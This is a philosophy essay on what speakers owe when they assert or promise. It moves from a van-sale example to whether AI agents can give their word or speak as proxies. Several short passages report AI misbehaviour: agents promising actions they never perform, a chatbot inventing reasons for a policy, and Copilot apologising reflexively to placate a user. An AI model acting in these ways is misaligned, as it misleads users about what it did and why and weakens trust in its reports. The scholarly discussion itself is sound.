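Brandom thus builds passing the buck into the definition of assertion. The speaker shares with others her entitlement, or right, to make the claim. Ana might be entitled to her claim because she watched the mechanic fit the belt, because it follows from other things she is entitled to say, or because the garage told her. Ben can then share her entitlement. If she fails to answer an appropriate challenge, she may lose it, and then Ben can no longer defend his belief by pointing to her.

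Brandom and his followers disagree about when Ana has to answer. For Brandom, she has to answer a challenger who asserts something incompatible with her claim and has an equal initial right to assert it, as Ben's mechanic does. Michael Rescorla would have her answer any request for reasons. Rescorla's rule fits the sale of a van better, because a buyer can reasonably ask "How do you know?" before he spends $6,000, and a seller who refused to answer until somebody contradicted her would look evasive.

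Shapiro notes that a speaker who asserts things lightly and retracts them at every challenge may lose the authority to have others rely on her. That could hurt Ana the next time she sells something, but it doesn't pay Ben's train fare. Marsili (2024) notes that philosophers often use "commitment" to cover both a speaker's liability to criticism if a claim is false and something further that asserting involves. Neither the criticism nor the duty to give reasons compensates the person addressed.

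### Is a statement a kind of promise?

Gary Watson's *Asserting and promising* (2004) examines how the two acts are alike. As Shapiro reports his view, someone who asserts a claim has a primary commitment to take responsibility for its being defensible, and therefore a secondary commitment to "make good" on it when somebody raises a relevant challenge. Brandom describes promising in a similar way. Ana has to hold the van, just as she has to be able to defend what she said about the belt, and she becomes liable if she fails to do either.

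According to Watson, someone who guarantees a product also undertakes to compensate the buyer if it is not as advertised, which someone making an ordinary assertion does not do. Owens treats a guarantee as a special kind of promise. A seller who guarantees that a house won't subside promises, in part, to shore it up if it starts to sink or else to pay for the damage. If Ana had guaranteed the belt in this sense, she would owe Ben a new one or the money for it, however good her grounds had been.

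The chapter *Telling* holds that to assert something is to promise to speak truthfully about it and, at the same time, to keep or break that promise. Doing her best is not enough for the speaker to keep it. So Ana broke her word about the belt as soon as she gave it, even if the garage had deceived her. This is stricter than Owens's view, on which a sincere speaker with good grounds has not yet done anything wrong. It partly reflects how Ben might feel, since he asked about the belt and not about Ana's efforts to find out. But it also implies that a careful seller who turns out to be wrong has broken a promise, and most people would excuse her.

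The two obligations differ in who can end them. If Ben finds a better van on Wednesday and writes to Ana, "Sell yours to whoever you like," she no longer has to hold hers for him. He can't release her in the same way from her obligation to tell the truth about the belt. He can tell her that it doesn't matter, decide not to complain, or forgive her, but what she said is still false, and anyone else who has read her message may still be relying on it. Treating the statement as a promise to speak truthfully doesn't remove the difference, because Ana has kept or broken that promise before Ben can release her from it. He could have told her beforehand that a guess would do, but then she would have been guessing, not telling him.

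Ana, by contrast, can retract her statement about the belt at any time, though she may still have to pay for losses it has already caused. She can't retract her promise to hold the van until Friday. If she writes on Wednesday that she has changed her mind, she gives Ben a useful warning but still has to hold the van.

Owens adds that nobody can promise by accident. A promisor has to communicate an intention to take on the obligation, and can avoid promising by saying "but I'm not promising". In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a man goes through a marriage ceremony with a former girlfriend, believing that she is standing in for his fiancée at a rehearsal. He behaves exactly like someone making a vow, but Owens thinks he is plainly free to marry his fiancée the next day. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah disagreed, holding that people promise whenever others can reasonably take their behavior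 as showing an intention to bind themselves. The disagreement matters when a listener receives words that nobody intended. If Owens is right, such words can't create a promise, though they can easily create duties of care and correction.

### Demands that only Ben can make

If Ana lies to Ben and breaks her promise to him, his sister may be just as angry as he is, but she can't accept an apology on his behalf. Darwall (2013) explains this in *Bipolar Obligation* by distinguishing between doing wrong and wronging someone. Wantonly destroying something beautiful, for example, may be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. When Ana breaks her promise, she does wrong and also wrongs Ben, because she owed it to him to keep her promise.

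Darwall holds that this gives Ben an authority nobody else has. Before Friday, he can insist that Ana keep the promise or release her from it. Afterwards, he can complain, seek an apology or compensation, or forgive her. Each of these involves one person addressing another. A sincere expression of regret that he found in her diary would not be an apology, because she had not addressed it to him and he could neither accept nor reject it.

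Darwall thinks that anyone, not only the victim, may blame a wrongdoer as a member of the moral community. He compares this with criminal law, where the public's representatives decide whether to prosecute, whereas in civil law the victim normally decides whether to sue. In *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, Darwall adds that someone with standing to blame a person in their own mind may lack standing to say so publicly. Molina describes a stricter tradition in which only the promisee may demand that the promisor keep her promise or blame her for breaking it.

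Ben's position is less exclusive for statements than for promises. Brandom's licence extends to anyone who learns of the assertion, and Nickel sees no reason in principle why bystanders can't demand that the speaker justify a statement. But he accepts that people who merely overhear a promise can't demand that the speaker keep it. So Ben's sister may be able to ask Ana how she knew about the belt, but she can't require Ana to hold the van.

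Darwall borrows an example from Joel Feinberg that shows why this standing matters. In Feinberg's imaginary Nowheresville, people think it wrong to step on others' feet unless the others don't mind. They treat this as a fact about what is permissible, and nobody has the authority to consent or to demand that others keep off. Everyone's feet might be safe there, but if someone did step on Ben's foot, he would have no more right to complain than anybody else.

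### Disappointed expectations or a transfer of authority

It is puzzling that Ana could give Ben such a claim just by typing a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes David Hume, who called this "one of the most mysterious and incomprehensible operations that can possibly be imagined". Many philosophers explain it by a duty to follow the rules of a useful or fair social practice, as T. M. Scanlon describes in *Promising* (1998). In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon argues instead that a promise-breaker wrongs the other person directly, by disappointing an expectation she deliberately raised.

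Scanlon's Principle F gives the conditions under which Ana would owe it to Ben to hold the van. She must voluntarily and intentionally lead him to expect that she will hold it unless he agrees otherwise. She must know that he wants to be assured of this, act in order to assure him, and have good reason to think she has succeeded. Both must also be aware of all this, and of each other's awareness. If these conditions are met, she is obliged to hold the van or get his consent not to, unless she has some special justification.

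Ben need not have done anything in response. In one of Scanlon's cases, a man asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have acted the same way without the promise, so the wrong in breaking it can't be that he relied on it and lost by doing so. According to *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, Principle F is the only one of Scanlon's principles on misleading others that requires the speaker to do what the listener expects. Under the others, a warning or compensation can be enough.

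Critics, including Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, think the argument is circular. Ana must hold the van because Ben expects her to, but he may expect it only because he thinks that a promise obliges her. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this charge but objects that his theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises. In Scanlon's own example, a lender accepts a spendthrift friend's promise to repay a loan only to avoid humiliating him. If the friend knew that nobody believed him, Principle F would not seem to apply, yet he would surely have promised.

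Owens's main objection is that predictions can raise the same expectations without creating the same obligation. A woman will enjoy a party only if a certain man stays away, and she asks him to assure her that he will. He replies that his doctor expects a vaccine to keep him in bed for the next 48 hours. This may reassure her more than any statement about his fickle intentions. If the doctor is wrong, the man should perhaps warn her, but he is free to go to the party, whereas a promise would have obliged him to stay away.

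Scanlon agrees that a warning is enough when someone has merely asserted something. Owens replies that Scanlon can't explain why a promise requires more. Whether the man predicts that he'll stay away or promises to, the woman wants to know if he'll be there, and he wants to remain free to go. Something other than her interest in information must explain why only the promise commits him to staying away.

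Extracting a promise can even make the promised act less likely. Owens imagines a driver who is happy to take a colleague home but hates being under an obligation. If she insists on a promise, he may resent it and let her down at the first minor difficulty. The promise still binds him, although both know she now has less reason to expect a lift. It is hard to see how his obligation could come from strengthening her expectation.

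Owens concludes that people want authority over some of each other's actions for its own sake, and that promising exists to provide it. His theory develops H. L. A. Hart's 1955 idea that a promisee has "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the promisor will do. If the driver merely intends to take his colleague home, he might reasonably change his mind on learning that she could do with the exercise, but once he has promised, she decides whether she needs the walk.

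This theory has trouble with promises that people ask for because they don't trust their later selves. A smoker asks the only tobacconist in town to promise not to sell him cigarettes, even if he later tries to release her from the promise. If she promised in order to give him authority, it is unclear whether she should follow his original request or his later one. Owens thinks the theory is right to leave this unclear, because most people would find it hard to say whether she wronged the smoker by giving in. Anyone who is sure that she should refuse has a reason to prefer another theory.

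Even so, Owens has the better explanation of why a warning doesn't free a promisor, and he can also accept that disappointed expectations do harm. When the other buyer made an offer, Ana should have told Ben at once, so that he could look elsewhere, and asked him to release her. If he refused, she had to hold the van. She could not choose to pay him afterwards instead, because, as Owens points out, someone who keeps the right to pay or give a warning instead of performing has not handed over the decision. Ana owes Ben compensation because she failed to keep her promise.

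The broken promise may also call for more compensation than a careless prediction would. Suppose Ana had promised to hold the van for Ben at $6,000, and similar vans cost $7,000. If she had only predicted that the van would still be there on Friday, Ben could at most ask for what he had spent because he relied on her prediction. Because she promised, he had a claim to the chance to buy that van for $6,000, so there is a case for also compensating him for the extra $1,000 a similar van would cost.

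### A source that only predicts

Now suppose that Ana writes nothing. The marketplace's software predicts how long each item will stay unsold, and Ben has never known it to be wrong. It predicts that the van will still be for sale on Friday, so he stops looking at other vans. Ana sells it on Thursday.

On Owens's view, nobody has broken a promise to Ben. His expectation was as well founded as any that Ana could have given him, but nobody had given him authority over the sale, and a more accurate forecast would not have done so either. Ana therefore did not need his permission on Thursday, and he had no promise to release her from.

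Scanlon would not count the forecast alone as a promise either, because Principle F applies only when someone intends to give an assurance. But on his theory it matters a lot who raised the expectation and why. If Ana had deliberately used the forecast to assure Ben that she would keep the van until Friday, and Principle F's other conditions were met, she might have to keep it even though she never meant to take on an obligation. Owens would say that she owed Ben only honesty and a timely warning, unless she intended to bind herself.

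The two theories also differ about how well a forecast could replace a promise. If promises matter mainly because they let people know what to expect, Ben loses little by relying on a forecast that is nearly always right. On Owens's view, he loses the right to decide, even when the forecast is correct.

The obligations and remedies below are moral ones, and a court may recognise more or fewer of them.

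| | What the speaker owes | What the listener can do |
|---|---|---|
| Statement: grounds | Have adequate grounds for it | Complain of carelessness and ask for the cost of having relied on it |
| Statement: sincerity | Believe it and not mislead | Complain of deceit and seek an apology or compensation |
| Statement: reasons | Defend it when someone challenges it | Ask for reasons and refer other challengers to the speaker |
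| Statement: correction | Withdraw and correct it if it proves wrong | Demand a correction |
| Statement: blame | Accept blame if it is false and there is no excuse | Blame the speaker and trust her less, or forgive her |
| Promise: performance | Do what she promised | Insist on it, or release her |
| Promise: warning | Say promptly if she may not be able to perform | Make other plans, or complain if no warning came |
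| Promise: release | Ask before doing something else | Agree or refuse |
| Promise: repair | Apologise and make good the failure | Seek an apology or compensation, or forgive her |

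## Can an AI system give its own word?

An AI agent can explain its claims to Ben, which the marketplace's forecast and the dashboard display could not do. If he asks how it knows about the belt, it can send him the garage's invoice, and if the invoice turns out to be for another van, it can withdraw the claim and apologise. People who stand behind their words do the same. So perhaps the agent gave Ben its own word, and he can hold the agent to it without involving Ana.

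Some philosophers deny that machines can assert or promise anything, though they differ on what machines lack. Others think that machines do something close to asserting.

### The testimony gap

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) makes the most direct argument against machine testimony. It starts from an older worry, the responsibility gap. Most writers on the ethics of AI agree that a machine that harms someone isn't morally responsible for the harm. Either some person is responsible or nobody is. It would be disturbing if nobody were, but it may be unfair to blame a person who had little control over the machine and couldn't have predicted what it would do.

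Sparrow and Flenady rely on Brandom's account of assertion to argue that the same difficulty affects what machines say.

1. Asserting something is an act. A speaker who asserts a claim commits herself to defending it, and others may criticise her if she can't.
2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible for her acts can take on such a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
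4. So machines do not assert anything, and their output is not their testimony.
5. So it is nobody's testimony until a person vouches for it, which means accepting responsibility for how far others can rely on it.

They call the result the testimony gap. If nobody vouches for the agent's message about the belt, Ben has no testimony about the belt. If Ana vouches for it, she may be answering for a statement she couldn't check. And if Ben treats her as having vouched for it when she hasn't, he may be holding her to a claim she never made.

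Sparrow and Flenady think people seldom notice the gap because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for a machine before anyone relies on it. Whoever reads its output is really trusting them. The person who vouches needs some way of telling whether the machine works properly, but she need not be able to explain how it works. It can be enough that she has watched it perform reliably over time and that her peers respect her judgement. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which an AI system may assert or deny a claim only if it can present a certificate of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". Sparrow and Flenady think no standard closes the gap permanently, because a community may always discover that it was wrong to accept a machine's output, much as later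 judges may overturn a precedent.

A lot depends on the claim that nobody can hold a machine responsible. Sparrow and Flenady argue that to hold something responsible, we must be able to imagine it feeling remorse and deserving punishment. They think we can tell remorse from irritation at the consequences only through things such as a face or a tone of voice, and something that looks like a filing cabinet has no such features. They accept that this is controversial, and say that any other reason for denying that machines are responsible would serve their argument equally well.

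But the argument may use "responsible" in two ways. Peirce's speaker accepts a penalty, while Brandom's has to give reasons. An agent may be able to meet challenges and withdraw false claims without feeling remorse. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that, for Brandom, speakers take on commitments only among people who recognise one another as entitled to make and assess claims. Ben can treat Ana's agent as bound to defend what it says, but it is much less clear that the agent can recognise Ben as entitled to demand a defence. Whether it can do so is a better question than whether it feels remorse.

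### A parrot that recognises red

Brandom uses a parrot to show how a report differs from a reliable reaction. Its trainer has taught it to reliably squawk "That is red!" when it sees something red. Someone who knows this can infer from a squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a photocell. But the parrot has not made a judgement. A person who says that something is red also commits herself to its being coloured and not green, and if she denies either, she has to take something back. We can use what she says as a premise in our own reasoning, but with the parrot our only premise is that it squawked.

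The listener loses less by this than it may seem. Once Ben has inferred from the parrot's squawk that something is red, he can work out that it is coloured. But he can't hold the parrot to that conclusion. By contrast, if Ana tells him that the belt is new and later mentions that it has done 90,000 miles, he can ask her which statement she means to stand by.

Sparrow and Flenady compare AI output to the parrot's squawks, but language models can trace many of the connections that the parrot misses. They concede that ChatGPT could already state, at least sometimes, that a red thing is coloured and not green, but they reply that grasping a concept also involves acting on it. In another of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but won't grab a favourite toy and run, so the child can't really mean it. They wrote that ChatGPT can't stop when a light turns red, and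 that nobody can hold it responsible if it fails to.

AI agents now act on some of what they say. An agent with a scheduling tool, for example, can promise a reminder and then set it. Tang and colleagues call such a promise anchored if the agent makes the necessary tool call before its turn ends. Every model they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised something its tools allowed and then failed to make the call. Telling the smaller models plainly what their software could do made no difference when they had a scheduler. These lapses are serious for anyone waiting for a reminder, but they don't show that agents can't act on their words. Better tools may prevent some of them, but wouldn't settle whether anyone can hold the agent responsible for the rest.

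Sparrow and Flenady also say that machine output has no conceptual content. Their main argument doesn't need this claim, and the claim makes ordinary complaints hard to understand. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots' sentences have meanings and can be true or false, and observes that developers who try to measure a model's honesty already assume this. Ben assumes it too when he complains that the message about the belt was false. A sentence can be false even if nobody has asserted it, as in a grammar exercise.

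### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also deny that today's systems assert things, but their argument relies on sanctions. They set two requirements for being able to assert. First, an entity's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that their job is to describe how things are. A language model trained only to predict text fails this requirement because its outputs need only be likely continuations, but further training for correctness may change that. Second, the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms.

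Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain what Butlin and Viebahn mean by this. People must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to being tracked in this way, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can track a chatbot's credibility, and they think some chatbots may be sensitive to this, since developers train them on human ratings of their answers. But they argue that losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests.

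They illustrate why interests matter by imagining a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds to their complaints, yet it seems wrong to say that they have sanctioned it or that it asserts anything. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that trusting an ordinary thermometer less is not a sanction, because the thermometer has no interests that would make our disapproval matter.

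Some human speakers also seem to have nothing to lose. A dying woman who names her attacker will no longer need her credibility, yet she plainly asserts something. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that she is still the kind of speaker whom others can sanction, even if they will never have the chance. Toddlers are a harder case, since Williams and Bayne point out that losing credibility isn't bad for them in any robust sense.

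It is also unclear what an interest is. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition. AI agents do pursue goals, however, and an agent that buyers distrust will sell fewer vans. This is bad for Ana, but it is bad for the agent only if failing at a task can harm something that may not mind failing. A chess program that loses its queen is less likely to win, but few people would say that the loss harms the program.

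### Memory, reputation and deposits

A longer memory would help Ana's agent respond to criticism, but it might not make the agent easier to sanction. If the agent remembered Ben's complaint about the belt, it could check for an invoice from then on before saying anything about repairs. It would then respond to criticism much better than a chatbot that forgets each conversation when the user closes the window. But the thermometer also responds to criticism, and memory alone gives the agent nothing more to lose.

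A reputation record would help buyers judge credibility. The marketplace could publish how often each agent's statements prove false, and the agent could take its score into account. But the record has to be attached to something, and Ana can close one agent's account and open another in a few minutes. If the marketplace instead keeps a single record for the underlying model, which may speak for thousands of sellers, the agent's score will depend on conversations that other copies had under other instructions. In either case, the losses from a bad record fall on Ana and the company that makes the model.

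A forfeitable deposit comes closer to the penalty in Peirce's account. Suppose the agent can make claims about a van's condition only after setting aside $500, which goes to Ben if a claim proves false. Ben then has some recourse. If the $500 is Ana's, she is the one penalised. But the agent might have its own account, which it uses to pay for things it needs in its work. Losing $500 would then make its tasks harder, and training could lead it to take care to avoid such losses.

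The deposit might be enough for Nickel's middle position, because it could make the agent as careful as a speaker who fears complaints. Butlin and Viebahn would still ask whether the agent cares about the money. Its behaviour alone can't settle this, since an engineer could also build a thermometer that takes more careful readings after losing coins. Someone who thinks having a goal is enough for having an interest can count the deposit as a real sanction, but will then find it hard to explain why the chess program has no interests.

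People take companies' word even though a company doesn't feel a fine either. But a fine costs the company's owners money, and they can dismiss the managers responsible. When an agent loses a deposit that belongs to nobody else, there may be no one who minds. Deposits are therefore more promising as a design feature that pays Ben and makes agents careful than as proof that an agent can give its word.

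### Does the agent have Ben in mind?

Telling Ben something seems to involve at least wanting him to believe it. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Tiehen argues that language models can't have intentions about anyone's mental states because they lack a theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. He leaves open whether they are conscious or have other kinds of intentions.

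The argument begins with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causes. Church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on days when the local church had held prayers for it within the past month, so P(rain | prayer) > P(rain). The economists who studied the records do not think that prayer caused the rain. Droughts led people to pray, and droughts there also tended to end in rain. If someone had made the church pray regardless of the weather, which Pearl writes as do(prayer), the chance of rain would have stayed the same, so P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain). A system that has data only on which events occur together can't determine whether prayer caused the rain, however much data it has, unless it starts with some assumptions about causes.

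Tiehen holds that language models learn only from data of this sort, so they do not understand causes. He takes a theory of mind to be a theory of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, so he concludes that models can't have one. On a widely held account of speech acts, a speaker asserts that it is raining only if she intends to make her listener believe it, partly by getting him to recognise that intention. Tiehen imagines the church in Murcia using a chatbot to handle prayer requests. It might write "Please God, make it rain" whenever people mentioned a drought, just as a priest would. He thinks it still wouldn't be praying, because it has no idea that anyone might respond to its words.

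Language models do well on many tests of theory of mind. Tiehen cites a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about six layers of nested mental states, such as knowing that you believe that I want you to imagine something that I hope you think. People answered 82% correctly. He replies that models may succeed by learning how words like "belief" and "desire" occur together, without understanding the states those words stand for. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) finds that much of this disagreement is about what "having" a theory of mind means. Some researchers require only that a system's answers match people's, while others require that it reach them in the same way. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested directly for a causal model of mental states and behaviour. But GPT-4o is an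 old model, and their result may not hold for the models behind today's agents.

The weakest part of Tiehen's argument is the claim about how models learn. Pearl's point applies to systems that only observe. Developers now also train models by letting them act and rewarding the results, and an agent that offers different prices to successive buyers is making the kind of intervention Pearl has in mind. Tiehen notes that some researchers are more optimistic than Pearl about what models can learn about causes. He also acknowledges that some theories of speech acts do not require thoughts about other people's thoughts. As Leonard's objection to the assurance view showed, the theories that do require them have trouble accounting for three-year-olds, who certainly tell their parents things.

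In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) thinks that machines can't give their word because they lack respect for the listener. When people give their word in a cooperative conversation, each considers the other's purposes when deciding what to say. Anyone who benefits from this kind of respect owes it in return. Ben would owe Ana an apology or an explanation if he walked away while she was in the middle of a sentence, but he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes its window halfway through a reply. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot can't have been showing him respect, and so can't have given him its word. He suggests that we owe chatbots no such respect because disrespect can't harm them.

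This argument is persuasive about what Ben owes the agent, but less so about what the agent can do for Ben. In the leftovers example, Henrik benefited from Serena's assurance because she took his needs into account. Ana's agent can do some of this. It can ask where Ben plans to drive, learn that he means to cross a desert, and look for the invoice before it answers. Ben may owe the agent nothing for this, but he still gets an answer that suits his needs.

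### Partial assertion, make-believe and AI-testimony

Williams and Bayne report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever consider current theories of assertion too closely tied to superficial features of human conversation, and expect that a more general theory would cover machines. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever have neither worked out such a theory nor shown that it would be better than the existing ones.

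Williams and Bayne think chatbots partly assert things. They take machine assertion seriously because part of a chatbot's function is to inform people, and because it can switch between apparent assertions, questions, warnings and fiction. It can also defend and retract what it has said, though not perfectly. Critics doubt that chatbots understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, grasp what their listeners think, or stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne argue that most of these abilities come in degrees. As evidence of something like belief, they cite an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two language models that tracked whether statements were true. When the researchers shifted the activity along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true.

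Williams and Bayne compare chatbots with toddlers. When a toddler is asked what she did today and says "Zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went there. She is on the way to asserting things, as a child taking a few unsteady steps is on the way to walking. They call this stage proto-assertion and place chatbots there too, though chatbots have different strengths and weaknesses from toddlers. A thermometer that recalibrates itself does not qualify as a proto-asserter, because it can't explain or defend its readings.

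The comparison describes chatbots well, but it doesn't give Ben anyone to hold to account. If a toddler says that the van's belt is new, he can reasonably ask her parents about it, but it would be silly to demand compensation from her. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that anything can be partly a speech act, and they seem right about promises. The abilities needed to make a promise may develop gradually, but Ben either has a claim to the van until Friday or he doesn't.

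In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2025) argues that critics and defenders of machine speech conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. Responding to norms is different from owning them. Ana's agent responds to the norms of assertion when it notices that two of its claims conflict and corrects one. To own those norms, it would have to treat its claims as commitments for which others may hold it accountable. Most of the evidence for proto-assertion is evidence that chatbots respond to norms.

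Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks the outputs of current chatbots are literally meaningless, but that people use them in a kind of make-believe. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him develop it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought such programs could make normal people delusional. Mallory thinks the secretary was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and that she may simply have wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters.

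Make-believe can still teach people about the real world. Someone who says that a town lies on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but she still tells her listener where the town is. Mallory thinks that people also learn from pocket calculators by pretending that they answer questions. Williams and Bayne object that this makes the difference between a chatbot and a calculator too small. Ben's case raises another difficulty, because he may well think that Ana is writing to him, and Mallory accepts that people who believe they are talking to a person are not engaged in make-believe. Even if Ben knows that Ana isn't writing, a pretend promise is little use to him, because he wants the van on Friday.

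In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) writes that standard theories assume a person who testifies must intend to do so, be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and be someone others can trust rather than merely rely on. Machines meet none of these conditions, yet people form beliefs from their output. Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, which is a way of gaining knowledge that requires none of them. An AI must generate an output that states or implies a claim, without direct human involvement. The listener must experience the output much as they would a person's testimony, and the claim must be true. A text message that a phone reads aloud doesn't count, because a person wrote it.

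This definition fits Ana's agent, but meeting its conditions is not enough for knowledge. Suppose the agent makes up the claim that the belt is new and happens to be right. Freiman's conditions are all met, but Ben does not know that the belt is new, just as Wilma did not know when Fred guessed correctly. Knowledge also requires some kind of reliability. Nor does classifying the agent this way settle whom Ben should complain to. Freiman traces responsibility back to the people and institutions behind the technology, but leaves open how they share it. Whether the agent's words count as Ana's is a separate question about proxies.

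### Explanations and apologies

Ben may care less about whether the agent asserted anything than about what happens when he writes to complain. Suppose the agent replies by explaining its mistake, correcting it and apologizing.

An explanation from the agent can be as good as one from Ana if it is true. If the agent says that it misread an invoice and sends Ben a copy, he can check for himself. But models sometimes invent reasons. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes an exchange from November 2024 with a chatbot running Meta's Llama model. When the user asked why it couldn't provide links to its sources, it cited copyright and neutrality. The user objected that these reasons made no sense, and the chatbot withdrew them and said that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy. People also make excuses unrelated to why they acted, so this doesn't show that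 machines can't give reasons, but Ben should put more weight on an explanation he can check.

Apologies depend much more on who makes them. Magnus and colleagues use the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of a full apology. These include that the person apologising acknowledges what happened, is actually responsible for it and accepts that responsibility, regrets it, commits to making amends and not doing it again, and feels appropriate emotions such as guilt or sorrow. An agent can state the facts, identify the harm and, if Ana has allowed it to issue refunds, offer Ben some money. Magnus and colleagues argue that it can't accept blame, feel sorry or have a change of heart. Doing better next time doesn't show that it had resolved to improve when it apologised.

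Chatbots also tend to apologise when someone complains, whether or not the chatbot has done anything wrong. In one of the exchanges, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost him $130. Copilot apologised before asking what the question was, and added that his trust was important to it. A person who apologised so readily would seem to care more about placating the other person than about what she had done.

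Magnus and colleagues argue that Mallory's make-believe doesn't help much here. Pretending that a chatbot asserts things can direct a user's attention to facts about the world, whereas pretending that it is sorry only adds to the fantasy about the chatbot. They accept that better systems could convey something useful by apologising. An agent might apologise more fully for more serious mistakes, refuse to apologise when it was right, and give a credible signal that it would avoid similar errors. Ben could learn a lot from such an agent about whether to rely on it again. But Darwall thinks a wronged person can accept or refuse an apology from someone to whom the answer matters, and Ben could not do that with the agent.

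An agent can therefore do much of what speakers owe when others challenge their statements. It can give reasons, correct itself and warn Ben that it may have been wrong. Critics say that it still has nothing at stake and can't feel remorse, and nothing in its explanations or apologies shows otherwise. These deficits matter most for blame and forgiveness, and much less when Ben demands to know where the claim about the belt came from.

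### Learning from an agent as from a thermometer

A reliabilist can accept nearly all of this and still hold that Ben learns from the agent. A process that tends to produce true sentences can give him knowledge even if it asserts nothing and can't be sanctioned, as a thermometer gives him knowledge of the temperature. Almotahari agrees that machines may pass on knowledge in this way, and compares them to reliable clocks and to the signals of animals such as macaques. He claims only that people who give their word pass on knowledge differently.

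An AI agent's output can be evidence for Ben without being testimony, just as anyone who knows the record of Brandom's parrot can learn from its squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady appear to deny this when they say that machine output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it. But they also allow that a person can watch a machine over time, conclude that it tracks something, and form beliefs on that basis, as long as she takes responsibility for them. If Ben's sister challenges him about the belt, he will have to defend the agent's reliability, as he would the dashboard's.

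An AI agent's reliability may be harder to defend than a thermometer's. A thermometer measures one thing, and its errors are usually small. Ana's agent may be nearly perfect when it reads from an invoice and very unreliable when it fills a gap in what Ana told it, and both kinds of answer can sound equally confident. Ben couldn't tell from a good overall record which kind he has been given. He could ask for the invoice, and if the agent sends it, he no longer has to rely much on the agent's word.

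## When do an AI agent's words count as those of the person it acts for?

Ana's agent may be able to give Ben her word even if it can't give its own. A press officer can commit a president to a denial while the president is asleep, without asserting anything herself. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, a statement by one party that commits another. If an AI agent can do this, it matters less to Ben whether the agent has beliefs or anything to lose, because he can take any complaint to Ana.

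### How a spokesperson commits someone else

A $20 bill can pay for lunch only because people accept it as money, whereas a gun can fire a bullet whatever people think of it. Ludwig calls a function that depends on acceptance a status function. A rook in chess also has one, so two players who have lost a rook can use a bottle cap instead if they both treat it as a rook. On his account, a spokesperson's sentences have the status function of committing her principal as if he had said the same thing to the same audience.

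For a spokesperson's words to count as the principal's, he must authorise her to speak for him. Listeners must understand the general arrangement and know that he has given her the job. There must also be a shared practice of treating one person's words as committing another. Jennifer Lackey objects that a police spokeswoman keeps her position even if sexist listeners ignore her. Ludwig replies that the practice depends on the much larger community that upholds the legal system, including the police chief's power to appoint her. By the same reasoning, Ben can't settle on his own whether AI agents speak for sellers.

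Ana gave her agent the job of dealing with buyers. It is less clear whether there is a shared practice of treating the agent's words as hers. Sellers on Facebook Marketplace already let software answer for them, and a buyer who got a wrong answer would probably blame the seller. But people have had little time to work out how far such an answer commits the seller.

If Ben thinks Ana is typing the replies herself, he doesn't know that a proxy is involved, and one of Ludwig's conditions fails. It would be perverse if this released Ana, because sellers could then escape responsibility for their agents' words by hiding the agents. Ben already expects the right person to stand by the replies, but he doesn't realise that she may refuse. The condition makes more sense as a protection for listeners, which a principal can't use against them.

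### Who is lying?

A spokesman once said on Richard Nixon's behalf that nobody had brought the president a certain decision about a man named Fitzgerald. Suppose this was false, and both Nixon and the spokesman knew it. Ludwig thinks Nixon would be the insincere one, because nobody expects a spokesman to believe what he says for his principal or to have evidence for it. The spokesman would instead be insincere if he claimed to speak for Nixon while believing Nixon wanted him to say something else, even if what he said was true.

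This view may excuse spokespeople too easily. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) argues that a principal and a proxy bring about the proxy's action together and can both be to blame for it. If an owner sells a defective property through an estate agent, and both know or ought to know about the defect, a buyer can rightly blame both. The two views are compatible, because a spokesman who knowingly repeats a lie helps someone else to lie, even though he doesn't lie in his own name.

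If Ana knew the belt was old and typed "tell buyers it's new", she would be lying to Ben through the agent. In the original case, she hasn't lied because she doesn't know what the agent has told him, and the agent probably can't lie. Ben may therefore have been told something false without anyone being insincere.

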